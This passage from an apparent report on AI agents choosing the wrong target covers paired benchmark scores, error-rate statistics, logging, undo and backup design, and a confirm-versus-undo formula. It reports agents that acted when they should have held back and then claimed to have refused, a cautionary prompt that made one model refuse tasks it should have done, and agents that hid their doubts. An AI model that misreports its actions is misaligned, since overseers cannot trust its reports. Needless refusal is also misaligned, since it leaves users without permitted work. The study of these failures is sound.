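| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

A test that measured only completed tasks would rank Gemini 3 Flash above the other two models. On average, the models got both tasks right in 51% of pairs where the request left out a necessary detail, but in only 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence.

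The researchers checked the tool log as well as the agent's reply. In 115 runs, the agent went ahead when it should have held back, then claimed to have refused. The log showed this in 98 of those runs. The other 17 involved tasks that asked only for information, so there was no forbidden action to look for in the log, and the researchers relied on another model's reading of the reply.

In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the problem had already appeared in a tool result and the agent carried on, so better information wouldn't have prevented them. Liu and colleagues also tried a strict instruction to check each request for ambiguity and conflicts, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired score from 40% to 63%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 59% to 51% because that model began to hold back on tasks it should have done. A developer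 who adds a cautionary instruction to a prompt should therefore rerun both halves of the test.

Each model attempted each task once, and its paired score is uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, so the top two are effectively tied. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released others. Runs ended when the agent asked a question, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the agent would have chosen the right patient after hearing the answer. The procedure above includes a simulated user to test this.

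### What zero errors can show

Suppose an agent chooses no wrong targets in 300 independent runs. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

At 95% confidence, the agent could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of error-free runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

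Babu and Indukuri's gate had no wrong targets in 300 runs, but those runs were five models doing the same 60 tasks. If the models always behaved alike on a given task, there would be only 60 independent results, and the error rate could be as high as about 5%. The gate also let the agent act in only 95 runs. Even if those were independent, the error rate among actions could be as high as 3%.

To estimate how many errors users will see, a developer has to combine the error rate in collisions with how often collisions occur. Suppose 2% of requests involve a collision, which is an invented figure, and 11.6% of those end in a change to the wrong account, as in the retail test. Then the expected number of wrong changes in 10,000 requests is

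10,000 × 0.02 × 0.116 ≈ 23.

With the complete lookup's rate of 5.1%, it would be about 10. The 11.6% is an average over the two orders of records, so it applies when the lookup is equally likely to return either customer first. If a shop's lookup always returns the older account first, all the errors will come from requests by the customer with the newer account.

At 23 errors per 10,000 requests, a test of 300 ordinary requests has about a 50% chance of finding no errors, while a test of 300 collisions would find about 35.

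### Recording each resolution

After release, a developer can investigate a wrong target only if the system recorded how the agent chose it. In their experiment, Babu and Indukuri logged the candidates the model saw, the identifier it selected, any clarification and, for one method, the evidence for the choice. A record for a misdirected contract might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
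| User's words | "Send it to John" |
| Candidates the agent saw | John Marsh, John Abara (complete list) |
| Evidence for the choice | The user wrote to Abara at 09:10 |
| Question and answer | None |
| Identifier in the call | j.abara@northgate.example |
| Result | Sent at 10:02 |

Here the candidates included Marsh but the agent chose Abara, so the developer should look at how it weighed the evidence. If Marsh had been missing, the developer would need to fix the search. If the identifier appears in neither the user's messages nor any tool result, the agent probably invented or miscopied it. Software can check for such identifiers before the call runs.

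The host should write the record from the actual messages and tool calls. Only the evidence field has to come from the model, and readers should treat it as cautiously as any explanation a model gives of its own choices. The log will contain other people's names and addresses, so the developer should restrict who can read it and delete old entries.

Most wrong-target actions produce no error message, but users often correct the ones they notice. A developer can find these corrections by searching for actions that someone undoes and soon repeats on another target, as hospitals do with retracted orders. If a user cancels an invitation to Abara and an identical one goes to Marsh four minutes later, the first was probably a mistake. The search should include changes users make by hand, since many will fix the invitation themselves. Users can't cancel a delivered email, but sending the same attachment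 to a second John soon afterwards is a similar clue.

As with the hospital measure, someone has to check a sample for false alarms, and the search misses mistakes that nobody noticed. To find some of those, the developer can randomly sample actions for which the lookup returned several candidates and ask the users whether the target was right. Each confirmed error can become a new test case, since the log already has the request and the candidates.

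### Repairing the damage

With delayed sending, the mail program holds a message for a set time, such as 30 seconds or ten minutes, so the user can cancel a misdirected email before it leaves. This doesn't help if the user has gone into a meeting and can't check the message in time.

Soft deletion hides a resource for a period before destroying it. It has to cover every route the agent can use to delete resources, which Railway's didn't at the time of the PocketOS deletion. The agent also mustn't be able to permanently delete the hidden resources itself. Soft deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites a file, because recovering the old contents requires saved versions.

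Backups need to be out of the agent's reach, as Railway's disaster backups were and Grigorev's automatic ones weren't. Restoring a backup loses any changes made since it was created, so a busy database needs frequent backups. The developer should also practise restoring them to find any that don't work before an emergency.

Message recall is meant to remove an email after delivery. In Microsoft Outlook it works only within one organisation, so it can't retrieve a contract sent to an outside client. It also can't remove a copy that somebody has saved.

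An undo also needs the right target. If an agent has moved three meetings and the user says "undo that", the agent has to work out what "that" refers to. It should take the identifier and the earlier state from the log instead of searching again.

The user should hear about a mistake immediately, including the exact target and what can still be reversed. If a message went to the wrong person, the organisation can ask them to delete it and confirm that they have. It also has to consider the people whose data or accounts were involved. If an agent cancels an order in a different Yara's account, that Yara needs to know so that she doesn't keep waiting for her parcel. Under British and EU data protection law, an organisation that has to report a personal data breach to the regulator generally has 72 hours to do so after learning of it. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them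 is high.

### When an undo period can replace a confirmation

An undo period saves the user from answering a prompt every time, but it helps only if they notice a mistake before it ends. Let q be the chance that the target is wrong, H the harm if the mistake stands, and C the cost of a confirmation. The user catches a wrong target with probability d if the agent asks first and u if it offers an undo period, and reversing the action costs R. The undo period is the better choice when

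q[(d − u)H + uR] < C.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of error, users catch half of mistakes when asked to confirm and 30% during an undo period, reversing an action costs 50p, and asking for confirmation costs 20p. For a lunch invitation with £2 at stake, asking first instead of offering an undo would reduce the expected loss from errors by about 3p. That is less than the 20p cost of asking, so the agent should send the invitation and offer an undo. For a salary file with £10,000 at stake, the reduction would be about £100, so the agent should ask first.

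The formula assumes that an undo restores everything, but moving a meeting back doesn't do that if an attendee has already booked a train for the new time. The user also needs a notice that names the target. The host should send it rather than the agent, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues gave an undo tool often didn't mention their doubts.

Disclosure can't be undone. Once Abara has read Marsh's contract, deleting the email doesn't take away what he learned. The undo period for a message therefore has to end before delivery. A sensitive message also needs a confirmation, but a short delay after the user approves it is still worthwhile, because people often notice a mistake just after they click "Send".
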